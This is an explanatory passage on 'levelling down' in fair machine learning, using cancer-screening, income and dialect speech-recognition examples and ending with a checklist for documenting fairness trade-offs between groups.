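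Their example of the problem is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can first label more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by labelling some white patients as low risk. More white patients then go without follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

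Mittelstadt and colleagues tested fairness constraints using the popular toolkits FairLearn and AI Fairness 360. The constraints improved the targeted rate for the worse-off group and reduced it for the better-off one. But the researchers acknowledge that this alone does not prove levelling down, because some of the reduction may have been necessary to help the worse-off group. Reports usually give only the gap between groups, which does not show the reduction.

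By their definition, choosing Q over P is not levelling down if group 1's loss can fall by 0.02 only when the other groups' losses rise by 0.30 each. If a model with losses of 0.48, 0.10 and 0.10 were available, choosing Q would harm groups 2 and 3 without any additional benefit to group 1. Developers who cite the worst-off group's gain to justify harming others therefore need evidence that the harm is necessary.

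Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down may be reasonable in some cases, such as when people compete for a scarce good and one group has an unfair head start, or as temporary pressure for change. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question. A developer could similarly withhold a model that works well only for the majority. But accuracy in cancer screening is not a scarce good that people compete for, and permanently reducing it for one group puts no pressure on anyone.

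An alternative is to set a minimum acceptable rate, such as a minimum recall, for every group. Lowering a better-off group's rate does not help meet this requirement. On census income data, this approach raised the rate of positive predictions for women to match the rate for men, which did not change. Overall accuracy was lower than when the rates were equalised in the usual way. The demonstration used training data, so it does not show how well the result would carry over to new people.

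However, a higher rate is not always a benefit. Developers can reach 100% recall by labelling every patient as high risk, and a lender can raise approval rates by lending to people who cannot repay. When developers set a minimum standard, a small change in the limit can also change which model they choose. If they choose the lowest average loss among models with no group above 0.50, they get P. If they lower the limit to 0.49, they get Q, and the losses for groups 2 and 3 each rise by 0.30. Developers need a reason for the limit they choose, such as the error rate at which the tool stops being useful.

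### Questions to answer and record

Before accepting a trade between groups, the people responsible should write down their answers to these questions:

1. What evidence shows that the other groups' losses are necessary? Have the developers tried a less extreme model, a larger one and better data?
2. What does each type of error do to a person, and is it equally harmful in every group?
3. Is the group with the highest loss also the most disadvantaged outside this task? If not, why should it come first?
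4. How many people in each group gain or lose, and does any subgroup do much worse than its group's average?
5. How much extra loss for a better-off group would be acceptable to spare a worse-off group one unit, and does the temperature or limit used in training match that answer?
6. Is there a level of error that no group should have to accept? If no available model meets it, should anyone use the system for that group at all?
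7. Can the worst-off group get help in another way, such as human review or a separate model?
8. Who made the decision, did the affected groups have a say, and what would reopen it?

Suppose P and Q are speech recognisers for three dialects. The developers would accept up to three extra errors in a better-served dialect to prevent one in a dialect whose error rate is 0.1 higher. That gives a temperature of 0.091, so they choose P over Q. They document that speakers of dialect 1 will face an error rate of 0.50 instead of 0.48, and that Q would have caused 30 errors for each one it prevented. Because an error rate of 0.50 makes the tool nearly useless, they offer those speakers human transcription and start collecting more recordings of their speech. They will repeat the comparison when the new data arrive.
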